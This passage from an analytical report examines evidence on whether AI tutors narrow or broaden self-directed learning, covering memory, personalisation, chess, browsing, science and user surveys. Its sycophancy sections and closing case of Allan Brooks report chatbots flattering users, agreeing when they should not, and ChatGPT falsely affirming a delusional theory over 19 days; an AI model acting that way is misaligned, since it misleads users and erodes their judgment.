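Their measure of diversity converts entropy into an effective number of claims, 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. By the same formula, a learner who spends 70 per cent of her time on economics and 10 per cent on each of three other subjects has about 2.6 effective subjects. A model that repeats a few claims constantly and makes many others only once therefore scores much lower than its total number of different claims.

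Every model produced a less diverse set of claims than a simple web search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, about 19 per cent more. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, though, and models that could draw on web pages averaged roughly 1,600 effective claims, compared with 940 for models relying on memory alone. On topics specific to one country, the models' claims often matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language Wikipedia.

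Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask about it in 200 ways, so the comparison describes what a whole population might see. An adult who reads two web pages could easily encounter fewer ideas than one who asks a chatbot five questions. The measure also does not check whether claims are true, so invented facts raise a model's diversity score. If smaller models invent more, this may help explain why they scored higher than larger ones, although Wright and colleagues suggest instead that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same information.

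### What memory and profiles change

The audits described so far tested systems that had no memory of the user. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the system has one. The researchers took 1,000 preferences that real people had expressed in conversations with chatbots. For each preference, they wrote a new request of the same kind that had a different setting and many reasonable answers.

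Suppose the bookkeeper once said that she loved podcasts about Germany in the 1920s, and now wants a historical period for a talk at her local library. Germany in the 1920s is one possible answer, but her request doesn't call for it. Tan and colleagues had six models answer each request ten times, with and without memory software, and counted how many answers differed in substance.

All ten answers were equivalent for about 6 per cent of requests without memory and about 34 per cent with it. The entropy of the answers fell by about a third with memory, averaged over five kinds of memory software. GPT-6-Sol, one of the newest models tested, lost the most variety, falling from 3.7 different answers in ten to between 2.2 and 2.8.

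When the models received the user's entire history instead of selected memories, variety hardly fell on average. Each history mixed the relevant conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones. Memory software selects notes that seem relevant, so it probably made the old preference much more prominent. If so, the narrowing depends more on which facts the system adds to a learner's question than on how much information it has about her.

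This is good evidence that memory can narrow suggestions, but the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. The researchers chose requests for which the old preference was a natural answer, and they tested published memory designs rather than the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Simple steps by users did not restore the lost variety, so someone who wants a fresh start on a subject is more likely to get it by turning memory off than by asking the assistant to be open-minded.

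Leaving out options can help when they wouldn't suit the user. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to separate this useful selection from harmful omission. They paired 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice and pooled the options that the models suggested, about 20 per request. They marked which options would be useful to each user and counted how many of these the tailored answers left out. Across 13 models, adding profiles and memories worsened the results for narrowing by an average of 41.7 per cent. This suggests that tailoring removes good options as well as irrelevant ones, although the people described in the profiles never judged the options.

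#### Agreement with the user

Wang and colleagues found a larger deterioration, 61.7 per cent, in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user when it should not. Their test used invented conversations as the stored memories. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) reports a test with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models generally became more agreeable when given this context, and short profiles drawn from memory had the largest effects, such as a 45 per cent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even with invented conversations unrelated to the user, so knowledge of the user cannot fully explain the effect.

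The study treated agreeing too readily and adopting the user's viewpoint as separate problems. Earlier conversations made models reflect a person's views more only when the models could infer those views from them. The bookkeeper's chats about refinancing her house might therefore make the tutor too quick to praise her reasoning without slanting its account of inflation. A month of complaints about government spending could have both effects. She might not notice, because people in Sharma and colleagues' experiment did not see a chatbot that shared their opinions as significantly more biased than a neutral one.

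Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgements and debates. Giving the models personal information about a user made them more emotionally attuned to that user, but whether it also made them less independent in their judgements depended on the role they were playing. Results from companion chatbots may therefore not apply to AI tutors. Researchers could check by giving a tutor a learner's mistaken explanation, with and without the learner's history, and counting how often it corrects the mistake.

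### Whether tutors adapt their teaching

*Learning Context Matters* tests whether GPT-5.2 chooses the right way to teach a particular learner, which is harder than choosing a topic to match her interests. The researchers used a standard questionnaire on motivation and study habits to create 50 fictional learners, all with the same calculus goal. For each learner, the model repeatedly chose the five most important of 22 teaching strategies, such as worked examples or goal setting. Sometimes it received the learner's description and sometimes only the goal.

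Descriptions of the learners shifted GPT-5.2's plans towards strategies that two experienced calculus teachers had classed as centred on the learner rather than the content. But for all 50 learners, the plans remained less learner-centred than the teachers' own choices. For one learner who was anxious about exams and gave up on dull material, the model added some goal setting but still mostly chose procedural strategies, while the teachers put more emphasis on motivation. The model also did not adjust for some traits that the teachers thought important, and adjusted for others that they considered irrelevant.

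The teachers are an uncertain standard. On average they agreed on only 2.1 of their five strategies, compared with about 1.1 expected by chance. Nobody tested whether the teachers' plans would teach calculus better, and the model wrote plans but didn't teach anyone. The result is therefore stronger evidence that personal information has a limited and somewhat erratic effect on the model's plans than that the plans are bad.

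Few studies of AI tutors follow the whole process of assessing the learner, adapting the teaching and measuring the outcome. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, the October 2026 review, examined 88 studies and found that only 20 included an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge or state of mind. Fourteen used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next, and nine of those also had an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome. The review cites some studies in which models adjusted little to students' errors, and others in which tutors told to teach at a certain level drifted away from it in long conversations. That drift could matter to someone who studies with the same assistant for months.

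These counts cover published studies, not the products people use. A chatbot can also respond sensibly to a learner's last message without keeping a separate estimate of what she knows. But the review gives good reason not to assume that a tutor adapts its teaching just because it has a memory or is labelled personalised.

### One learner's range and everyone's range

A tutor that hardly adapts to its learners may show them all the same material, such as Euclid's proof when they ask about primes, but it cannot put each of them in a different filter bubble. If a tutor remembers each learner's history and bases its suggestions on it, those suggestions may narrow what each learner sees while making learners more different from one another.

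Memory can worsen the narrowing of an assistant's suggestions to each person while reducing convergence across the group. For example, eight people might regularly ask an assistant what to study next. Without memory, it suggests inflation half the time and unemployment the other half to everyone, so each person's suggestions have an entropy of 1 bit, and so do the group's pooled suggestions. With memory, it suggests the same topic to a person every time, based on that person's interests, and no two people get the same topic. Each person's entropy falls to 0, while the group's rises to 3 bits.

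Tan and colleagues' figures measure the variety offered to one user, while Kirsten and colleagues' measure the variety many strangers would get, so neither can substitute for the other. An audit could measure both by sending the same request many times under each of many user histories, then calculating the entropy of the answers within each history and across all of them. If the histories were similar, as they might be among beginners in economics, the system's memory of them could reduce both kinds of variety.

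The evidence so far suggests that current systems have some of each problem. They give everyone the same standard examples, and their teaching plans adapt less than expert teachers' plans do. Memory can also make their suggestions narrower and their replies more agreeable. The bookkeeper could get the usual textbook account of inflation, illustrated with mortgages, and praise for her questions. Whether she stays within that account depends on what else she reads and asks, which researchers can learn only by observing people.

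## Records of what people do outside the laboratory

Published papers and logs of chess games and web browsing record how people behave when nobody has told them to use AI. In this respect, these people resemble self-directed learners more than most participants in experiments do. But because they chose whether to use AI, those who did may differ from those who didn't in ways that affect the results, a problem called self-selection.

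Suppose 200 adults study economics for a year, and half of them are keen. Keen learners improve by 20 points on a test and the rest by 5. An AI tutor makes no difference to anyone. If 80 of the keen learners and 20 of the others use the tutor, its users will improve by an average of 17 points and everyone else by 8. The tutor will seem to add 9 points although it had no effect. Self-selection can also hide a benefit. If people turn to a tutor mainly when they are struggling, its users may do worse than other learners even though it helps them.

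Following the same person over time lets researchers remove the influence of anything that stays constant, such as talent, but not of enthusiasm, which changes. The bookkeeper might question her tutor every evening in a month when economics excites her and ignore it during tax season. She would learn more in the first month, but researchers could not tell from the records how much of the difference came from the tutor. To find out, they need an event unrelated to her enthusiasm that changed her use of the tutor, such as an outage or a redesign.

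### Chess players who reviewed their games

*Who Benefits from AI?*, by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, examines more than five years of records from the free chess site Lichess. After a game, players can have a chess engine rate every move and show what the best one would have been. Unlike the chess-club members in the trial by Poulidis and his colleagues, these players get help only after they have done their own thinking.

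Lichess records whether someone reviewed a game but not who did it. Riedl and Bogert therefore used 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly requested any review. They measured performance by the accuracy of the person's moves in each game, from 0 to 100, and skill by Elo rating, which reflects past wins and losses. Most players reviewed nothing. Those who did reviewed 21 per cent of the games they had won or drawn but only 11 per cent of their losses, from which they had more to learn.

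When the researchers followed the same players over time, reviewing games made no overall difference to their later accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.05 points for each loss they reviewed and fell by the same amount for each win. A player who reviewed 20 losses would therefore improve by about 1 point, which is small compared with the game-to-game standard deviation of 6.5 points.

Riedl and Bogert then tried to remove the influence of motivation with a technique called a control function. It works in three steps:

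1. **Predict who asks for a review.** The researchers used two facts that they thought affected access to the feature but not the desire to improve: whether the player had ever used it before, and how many games other people had reviewed that day.
2. **Keep what the prediction misses.** Some players ask for more reviews than these facts would suggest. The researchers treated the excess as a sign of motivation.
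3. **Adjust for it.** They added this measure to the comparison of players' accuracy, along with a similar one based on losing games.

After this adjustment, the estimated effect of reviews was zero, even for reviews of lost games. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much by other means, such as the site's puzzles and opening drills.

I would not put it so strongly, because both parts of the adjustment are open to doubt.

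Prior use of the feature does not cleanly separate access from motivation, because a player who has used it before has already shown some interest in improving. The measure based on losing seems to record whether the player lost the same game whose accuracy the researchers were trying to explain. People who have learnt to play better lose less often, so adjusting for losses could remove a real gain. The study is stronger evidence that simply comparing users with non-users would mislead than that reviewing games teaches nothing.

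Better players used the reviews more productively. A player one standard deviation above average in skill had about 23 per cent higher odds of reviewing a loss. Each review was also associated with a larger gain among players in the upper half for skill (0.037) than among those in the lower half (0.021). Riedl and Bogert argue that access to AI therefore widens the skill gap. But both gains include the influence of motivation, and if reviews have no effect of their own, the better players would have pulled ahead without them. Still, the records are evidence against the hope that free access alone will help weaker learners catch up.

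### Whether players' openings became more alike

Riedl and Bogert also used the openings people played to measure convergence. Chess players classify openings, the first few moves of a game, with standard codes. Riedl and Bogert defined diversity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly games are spread over these codes. The coefficient is 0 when every opening is equally common and approaches 1 as games concentrate on a single opening.

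If players use four openings 25 times each in 100 games, the Gini coefficient is 0 and diversity is 1. If they use one opening 70 times and the other three 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.45 and diversity falls to 0.55. A busy day would include more openings because it had more games, so the researchers drew 100 games at random from each day, calculated the diversity, and averaged the results of 100 such draws.

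Groups of players who had reviewed more games used a less diverse set of openings (a correlation of −0.59). But committed players also read opening books, so this could be self-selection again. Riedl and Bogert therefore looked at 42 updates to the site between 2020 and 2023, 24 of which mentioned analysis, the site's name for reviews, in their release notes. Few players would have known an update was coming, so a sudden change in openings afterwards is unlikely to reflect a change in which players were committed. The researchers compared the days before and after each update, and did the same for 100 dates without one.

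| | Change in diversity, 15 days either side | Change in diversity, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| 24 updates that mentioned analysis | −0.14 SD | −0.27 SD |
| 18 other updates | +0.19 SD | +0.17 SD |
| 100 dates without an update | −0.06 SD | −0.04 SD |

The standard deviation here measures how much diversity varies from day to day across the site, so the figures cannot be converted into a number of openings lost. The changes after both kinds of update are statistically significant, though the fall of 0.14 SD is only barely so.

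This is more convincing than the correlation, but it assumes that the 24 updates led people to review more games, which Riedl and Bogert did not check. The updates also came about every 22 days on average, so many of the periods overlap, and the same day can count as "after" one update and "before" the next. Some of the convergence may also be harmless. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that diversity could fall because players have learnt to abandon bad openings.

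Players across the site could converge on the same openings without any one player using fewer, so Riedl and Bogert tested specialisation separately, by checking whether people repeated an opening from their previous five games. Having twice as many past reviews was associated with only about 3 per cent higher odds of repeating one. The association was slightly stronger among skilled players.

The engine differs from an AI tutor in ways that matter for both results. It is not a language model, does not explain its evaluations in words, and does not suggest topics based on a player's history. It also evaluates a position the same way for everyone, which could well make players more alike, but that result may not carry over to a tutor with memory.

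### Browsing after people start using AI

An AI assistant could reduce the range of what people read by answering questions they would once have taken to other websites. Gholami and colleagues looked for this effect in the browsing records of a large American panel. They identified 4,394 people who started using a language model between August 2023 and January 2024, and dated each person's adoption to the first of three consecutive weeks of use.

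Because people started at different times, Gholami and colleagues could compare those who had begun with those who had not. Suppose one person adopts ChatGPT in October and another in January. Between September and October, the first goes from 30 websites a week to 36, and the second, still without AI, goes from 28 to 30. The second person's increase suggests that everyone browsed a little more that month, so the estimated change from adoption is 6 − 2 = 4 websites. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the 12 weeks before and after adoption, and adjusted for visits to email sites as a rough guide to how much time a person spent online.

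People visited a wider range of websites as soon as they adopted a language model. The increase shrank over the following weeks but did not disappear. Visits to search engines also rose at first, but the later estimates are too uncertain to interpret. In weeks when adopters visited a language model once, they visited about 2.4 more websites and made 6.6 more searches than in weeks when they did not use one.

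The comparison controls for lasting differences between people, but not for whatever made someone adopt AI in a particular week. A decision in October to learn economics might lead the bookkeeper both to open ChatGPT for the first time and to visit 20 unfamiliar websites that week. The definition of adoption may also exaggerate the initial jump, since it guarantees that people were online in each of their first three weeks. The records are therefore good evidence against a large, immediate fall in browsing, but weak evidence that AI makes people explore.

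#### Sessions with and without AI

Gholami and colleagues used a second, more detailed set of records from 308 American Chrome users who had agreed to install tracking software from May 2025. They divided browsing into sessions, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. Among people who used AI, sessions with both AI and a search engine included an average of 20.8 websites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with search alone and about 6 for sessions with AI alone.

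Session length explains much of the difference in how many websites people visited. The median session with search lasted nearly two hours, long enough to include several unrelated tasks, and longer sessions give people more chances to use both search and AI. Someone who starts a session only to ask ChatGPT for a synonym will visit few websites, whatever she thinks of the answer. Sessions with neither tool also reached only about 6 websites, so the pattern is not good evidence that AI narrows browsing on its own or broadens it when combined with search.

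The researchers therefore compared each person's sessions with one another and adjusted for session length. After this adjustment, sessions with both tools reached only 2.1 to 2.3 more websites than those with search alone. Sessions with AI alone reached about half a website fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may not have caused even these differences, because people may choose to use both tools for more complicated questions. Gholami and colleagues make the same point about Google's AI Overviews. Sessions that included one reached more websites, but Google tends to show them for queries that lead people to read widely anyway.

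#### How concentrated the visits were

Gholami and colleagues say in their introduction that the visits that follow AI use are "systematically less concentrated" than those that follow a search, but in their abstract they say only that these visits are no more concentrated. Their figures support the weaker claim. They use two measures, the concentration index, which rises as one destination receives a larger share of visits, and entropy, which falls.

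| | Index, next 5 minutes | Index, whole session | Entropy, next 5 minutes | Entropy, whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a question to AI | 0.639 | 0.634 | 0.711 | 0.726 |
| After a search, by people who use AI | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| After a search, by people who do not | 0.674 | 0.654 | 0.623 | 0.682 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both describe people who use AI. On the index, visits after AI were very slightly less concentrated over the next five minutes and very slightly more concentrated over the whole session. Entropy was a little higher after AI in both periods. The researchers give no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be noise. It is also unclear whether the figures describe individual websites, as in the text, or categories of website, as in a note to the table.

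None of these measures distinguishes learning from other browsing. The second study included only people who had recently shopped online, and an evening comparing kettles on 20 sites would count as wide exploration. The bookkeeper could visit 20 websites about mortgage rates and learn less about the range of economics than from one good online textbook.

### Scientists' output and the range of their topics

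Scientists choose many of their own questions, and their publications record those choices over decades. But scientists have training, colleagues and funders, so they are an imperfect guide to what self-taught adults would do. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They applied a language model to the titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 papers that had used AI.

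Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, but their papers collectively covered a narrower range of subjects. To measure that range, the researchers converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers and treated it as a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then measured the distance from the average point of a batch of papers to the farthest paper in it. This distance, which they call "knowledge extent", was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. One distant paper could distort this measure, but the researchers repeated it with 1,000 batches in each field, and the AI papers also had lower entropy, another measure of spread.

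Papers that cited an AI paper covered slightly more ground (3.46 per cent) than those that cited another kind of paper, so the narrowing did not come from individual papers leading to narrower research. But the papers that cited an AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often. Hao and colleagues suggest that many researchers start from the same popular results and take little notice of each other. The amount of available data, rather than topic popularity or funding priorities, explained where scientists used AI.

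Self-selection affects both findings. Productive scientists may adopt new methods sooner, although the difference in output remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. The finding on range is affected because scientists can use AI only on questions that suit it. Papers that share any specialised method, such as a type of microscope, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total. The comparison therefore shows that AI research is more concentrated than other research, but not that AI has narrowed science as a whole.

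Most of the AI in these papers was software that finds patterns in data, which is very different from a tutor. The researchers also describe their results for the period since ChatGPT as preliminary. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a similar concentration. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers.

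AI can also broaden what people study when it supplies information that was missing. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins, including many that nobody had determined by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. By analogy, a tutor might broaden what the bookkeeper studies if it made a neglected subject easier to start, and narrow it if it worked well only on subjects that are already popular.

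#### Since language models arrived

Two studies of more recent papers found little sign that language models have narrowed science so far. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16 per cent above the earlier trend. The share publishing in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 per cent. Papers were also spread more evenly over topics, so the scientists did not all move to the same few topics.

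The study also shows clear self-selection. Zheng and colleagues estimated each scientist's use of AI from how closely the wording of their papers resembled AI-assisted writing. Those with the strongest signs of AI use already ranged over more fields before ChatGPT existed, so comparing scientists only in 2025 would have made the whole difference look like an effect of AI. The gap widened after 2022, and the researchers suggest that adventurous scientists took up AI and then became more adventurous with its help. These scientists may also have been going to branch out anyway, and used AI to write in an unfamiliar field's style.

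Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured convergence more directly. They took 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and calculated how much the technical terms in pairs of papers differed. In physics and mathematics, the average difference hardly changed after 2022. Computer science papers became more alike, but at a steady rate that began well before ChatGPT.

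Much of the sharp rise in measured similarity among health and life science papers after 2022 came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles, which journals increasingly require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these stock phrases, most of the rise disappeared. Similarity scores can reflect a shared format rather than shared ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues also found with models' replies.

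### Questions that assistants ask in real conversations

Browsing logs and publications cannot show what happens within a conversation. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied four public collections of chats to find out how often the assistant's questions encourage people to explore. They separated questions that invite someone to look for causes, examine an assumption or consider another view from questions that only keep the task moving. If the bookkeeper blames government spending for inflation, "What evidence would change your mind?" encourages exploration, while "Would you like me to continue?" only keeps the task moving.

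Between 17 and 28 per cent of the questions were exploratory. Most of these were requests for missing information, causes or further possibilities, and few prompted people to reflect on their own reasoning or take another person's perspective. The models are older, and questions from newer assistants or study modes may be better.

The researchers then tested whether users were more likely to express curiosity after exploratory questions. They paired each exploratory question with an ordinary one from the same family of models, on the same broad topic and after similar earlier messages. Another model judged whether the user's next message expressed curiosity. In the three collections of real AI chats, this was about 10 to 14 percentage points more likely after an exploratory question. In the fourth collection, where people had written the assistant's replies, the difference was 1.5 points.

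Self-selection may also explain part of this. Assistants asked exploratory questions most often when users were already discussing research or asking how and why, and matching on broad topics cannot fully adjust for a person's interest. The results are also inconsistent. Borah and colleagues followed conversations over five further messages. After exploratory questions, users were less curious for the first three messages and only 1.4 percentage points more curious by the fifth. The researchers call this late reversal "encouraging", but such a small difference is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

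They also asked 50 Americans to compare a direct answer, an ordinary question and an exploratory question as replies to the same message. People most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often chose the exploratory question as the reply that would keep them thinking. They welcomed questions most when the message asked for advice or concerned creative work or research, and less when it asked for an explanation. The bookkeeper mostly asks for explanations, so developers who followed these preferences would design the AI to give her the answer and leave her to think of the next question.

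## What self-directed learners report

If browsing records showed that the bookkeeper read only about economics in March, only she could say whether she meant to. She can also describe why she opened the tutor, how she uses it and whether she feels she is getting anywhere. She is much less reliable about her own skill, as were the Turkish pupils who misjudged their exam results. She also cannot name a topic she has never come across, so she could honestly tell an interviewer that nothing seems to be missing.

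### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

The largest set of such reports comes from Anthropic, which sells the AI assistant Claude. In one week of December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 8.4 per cent mainly wanted help with learning when asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. When later asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that wish, 9.9 per cent said it had helped with learning.

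Those figures put each person in a single category. Anthropic also counted everyone who discussed learning in any substantial way, and 33 per cent mentioned a benefit. In another count, 17 per cent raised "cognitive atrophy", the loss of skill or independent thought through relying on AI. Most people who mentioned learning benefits had experienced them, but only about half of those worried about atrophy had seen it firsthand, in themselves or others.

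An Indian lawyer who had feared mathematics since school went back to trigonometry. The lawyer also read 15 pages of *Hamlet*, using AI to put the paragraphs into simple English. A South Korean user told the interviewer, "I got excellent grades using AI's answers, not what I'd actually learned."

| | Had experienced learning benefits | Had seen atrophy firsthand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 8% |
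| Students | More than half | 16% |
| Teachers | – | 24% |
| Academics | – | 19% |
| Tradespeople | 45% | 4% |

Self-employed researchers and people without a job resembled the tradespeople. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people learn by choice, and do more harm in institutions where they use it as a shortcut. But the groups also differ in what they can notice. A teacher reads the work of dozens of students and can compare it with last year's, while an electrician who learns with AI mostly observes himself and may never take a test without it. Students are a fairer comparison because they also mainly describe themselves, but their exams can expose weaknesses that an electrician's ordinary work does not. Some of the tradespeople also may not have chosen what they were learning.

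Many of the people who worry about atrophy also value AI for learning. In Anthropic's data, 33 per cent of people mentioned learning and 17 per cent mentioned atrophy, so if the two were unrelated, about 5.6 per cent would have mentioned both. Anthropic examined five such pairs of benefit and harm, and people mentioned both sides 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as chance would predict. Even at the lowest ratio, 9 per cent would have mentioned both learning and atrophy, which is more than half of those who mentioned atrophy.

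The order of the questions probably inflates these ratios. People first described what they wanted from AI and then how AI might develop in ways that conflict with it, so someone who had just praised AI as a teacher had a reason to talk about its effect on thinking. Anthropic argues that the order would have raised all five ratios about equally, but a matching harm may come to mind more easily for some benefits than others.

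*What do you want from AI?*, an essay that draws on Anthropic's appendix, reports that benefit and harm were more strongly correlated among people describing their experience (0.20 on average) than among people describing their expectations (0.07). The essay concludes that people discover the costs through use. Another possible explanation is that heavy users have more of both to describe.

Selection matters more than any of this, because the people who answered were active users who had found Claude worth keeping, and they probably included few people who had tried to learn with AI and given up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the benefits, and its own model conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations for staff to review. The company did publish the unflattering figures, but the interview format could still shape what people said. One participant posted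 a transcript, *Anthropic Research Study*, in which they asked for reminders and an up-to-date calendar. Claude restated this as a wish to free up "mental bandwidth" for the work that mattered, and the participant agreed. The interviews are useful evidence that both experiences are common among keen users, but a poor guide to how common either is among everyone who has tried to learn this way.

### Adults who learn alone

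*Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) reports a survey of 776 adults in Germany, conducted through Prolific in February 2025 by researchers with no product to sell. Of those surveyed, 678 used language models for learning. The researchers classed about a quarter of these learners as "Self-Guided Explorers", a group similar to the self-directed learners this report is about. Among the explorers, 85 per cent used AI for hobbies or lifelong learning, and 91 per cent did so on a smartphone.

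Of the 678 learners, 89 per cent felt that AI had improved their learning or productivity, though most of them chose "somewhat" rather than "to a great extent". The most common complaint, made by 68 per cent, was misinformation, yet many of the same learners used AI to check facts. When studying with AI, 89 per cent mostly worked alone, so they usually had nobody with them to question an answer.

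Few respondents felt they relied on AI too much. The explorers worried about this less than the heaviest all-round users did. Each additional point of worry was associated with about 21 per cent lower odds of being an explorer rather than one of those users. Perhaps the explorers depend on AI less. Terzimehić and colleagues also suggest that learners may feel in control while the tool influences them, or overrate their ability to use it, which would be Bracker and van Woudenberg's "autonomy self-deception". A survey without a test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

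Even habits are hard to report accurately. In one set of answers, the learners' average use was 47 minutes a week. In another, nearly half said they learnt with AI for at least half an hour on a typical weekday, and one in nine said more than two hours, which would put the average above 140 minutes a week.

#### People teaching themselves languages

*From Attributes to Action*, a study presented in April 2026, sorted 753 people who used ChatGPT to learn languages into highly engaged (46.8 per cent), moderate (46.7 per cent) and cautious (6.5 per cent) users. The groups differed in attitude to AI, confidence, motivation, and use of strategies and resources. *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries* (2025) gives a very similar list of personal attributes that may influence how far people direct their own learning with AI. In interviews, 13 of the 753 learners described using ChatGPT for immediate corrections,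 new words and phrases, conversation practice and explanations of confusing points.

The study concludes that AI amplifies people's existing self-direction rather than creating it. This is plausible and fits the trials in which better-organised students got more from a tutor. But sorting people by their present attitudes shows only that confident, motivated learners use ChatGPT more. To show amplification, researchers would have to measure the same learners before they started using AI and again some months later, and find that the gap in self-direction between them had grown.

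*Reconceptualizing Self-directed Learning in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 YouTubers about learning languages with ChatGPT and on an analysis of their videos. It describes their learning on two levels: the interplay between a learner's traits and daily activities, and the wider setting, in which the technology and the politics and culture around it keep changing. The study helps explain what a learner has to manage, since a routine that works with one model may not work with the next. It is weak evidence about typical learners, because people who make videos about their methods have an audience to please and a reason to present those methods as successful.

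#### Copying without checking

*How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn* (Petrova, 2026) reports a survey by Hui Zhao and Huijuan Gu of 487 undergraduates in Henan, China. Students who said they used AI thoughtlessly, copying its answers without checking or understanding them, also reported less self-directed learning. Zhao and Gu fitted a model in which thoughtless use lowers students' confidence, which reduces their motivation and, in turn, their self-direction.

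The survey doesn't fully support the headline. The students answered all the questions at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether copying makes students doubt themselves or students who already doubt themselves copy more. Petrova makes this point later in the article.

The questions also overlap. Agreeing that AI "is more capable than I am in learning and problem-solving" counted as a sign of thoughtless use, and believing that one can master complex material independently counted as a sign of confidence. A student with a low opinion of her abilities would tend to score badly on both even if she never copied anything. With current models, a student who agrees with the first statement may also simply be realistic.

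### Freelancers who check with other people

Some self-directed learners have to find out whether they have really learnt a skill, because clients will pay them to use it. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and interviewed 20 of them. All had used AI to learn new skills. Most learnt whatever clients were asking for, which limited their freedom to choose what to learn. One had to learn a new project-management program for nearly every client.

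These freelancers mostly used AI to plan their learning. They asked it to break a skill into steps that would fit around their work, or to give a quick overview of a programming language. But when they rated six ways of learning, 70 per cent gave high marks to self-paced courses and only 54 per cent to lessons guided by AI. One complained that AI gave a different plan for learning digital marketing each day, even in reply to the same question. Another kept getting code that relied on outdated software, and a third freelancer had to check that the courses and books AI recommended existed.

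The changing plans were annoying but also useful. A learner who asks three times can see that there are several routes into a subject, when they might otherwise take the first plan for the standard one.

The freelancers took harder questions to other people. Imteyaz and colleagues attribute this partly to traceability, meaning that a learner knows who gave the advice, what that person has done and how it turned out. One freelancer learnt about state employment rules from an acquaintance who worked in human resources, and used what he taught her to win a contract. Competition limited this kind of help because few people wanted to train a rival. The bookkeeper has no rivals in her study of inflation, but she also has no client who would notice her mistakes.

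### From a startup to OpenAI

Gabriel Petersson, a Swede who left school at 17, is a well-known self-directed learner who credits ChatGPT with helping him learn machine learning in depth. According to *A high school dropout who got hired at OpenAI says he used ChatGPT to learn Ph.D.-level AI*, he learnt from the top down. He asked ChatGPT which project to build, had it write the code and fixed the errors with its help. Then he questioned it about one component at a time until he understood the underlying ideas. A university course would normally start with those ideas and end with the project.

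*This high school dropout now makes six figures at OpenAI* (Fore, 2026) supports the outline of Petersson's career. He worked at startups, then spent a week of 16-hour days building a website for the AI company Midjourney and sent the company a video explaining the code. Midjourney hired him in 2023. OpenAI, which had once rejected him, hired him as a researcher in December 2024.

He therefore had several checks that did not depend on ChatGPT's assessment of him. His programs either ran or failed, and he knew enough to tell what they were supposed to do. Engineers at Midjourney watched him explain his work before they hired him, and then saw his work every day. He also acted on what he learned from OpenAI's first rejection.

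How much of this he owes to ChatGPT is much less certain. He had worked in software for about three years before ChatGPT existed, so he did not come to machine learning as a beginner. In the article, Fore attributes Petersson's success to showing employers what he could build, and does not discuss learning with ChatGPT. Petersson also now works for the company that makes ChatGPT. His method is also limited to teaching the ideas a project needs. If the bookkeeper built a spreadsheet to forecast inflation, she could learn a great deal about price indices and nothing about hyperinflation.

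### Nineteen days with a false theory

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, also left school early. In May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what followed. Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time, and within 36 messages ChatGPT was comparing him with the most advanced thinkers in physics. Over the next 19 days, it falsely told him that his theory could break modern encryption and decode signals from space.

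Brooks was not credulous in any simple way. He looked for a second opinion again and again:

| What he did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional | It said no, each time |
| Sent screenshots to four old friends | They were enthusiastic |
| Wrote to security agencies and cryptographers | One expert sent him test puzzles, then stopped replying; the rest were silent |
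| Described the theory to Google's Gemini | It said that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked |
| Heard from his brother that he should snap out of it | ChatGPT gave him reasons to discount this |
| Wrote to astronomers, including junior ones | Nobody replied, and he began to doubt |
| Asked Gemini, in a new chat, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong | It put the odds that it was real near zero |

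After the last of these, he spent half an hour copying replies back and forth between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT wrote that it had all been fake.

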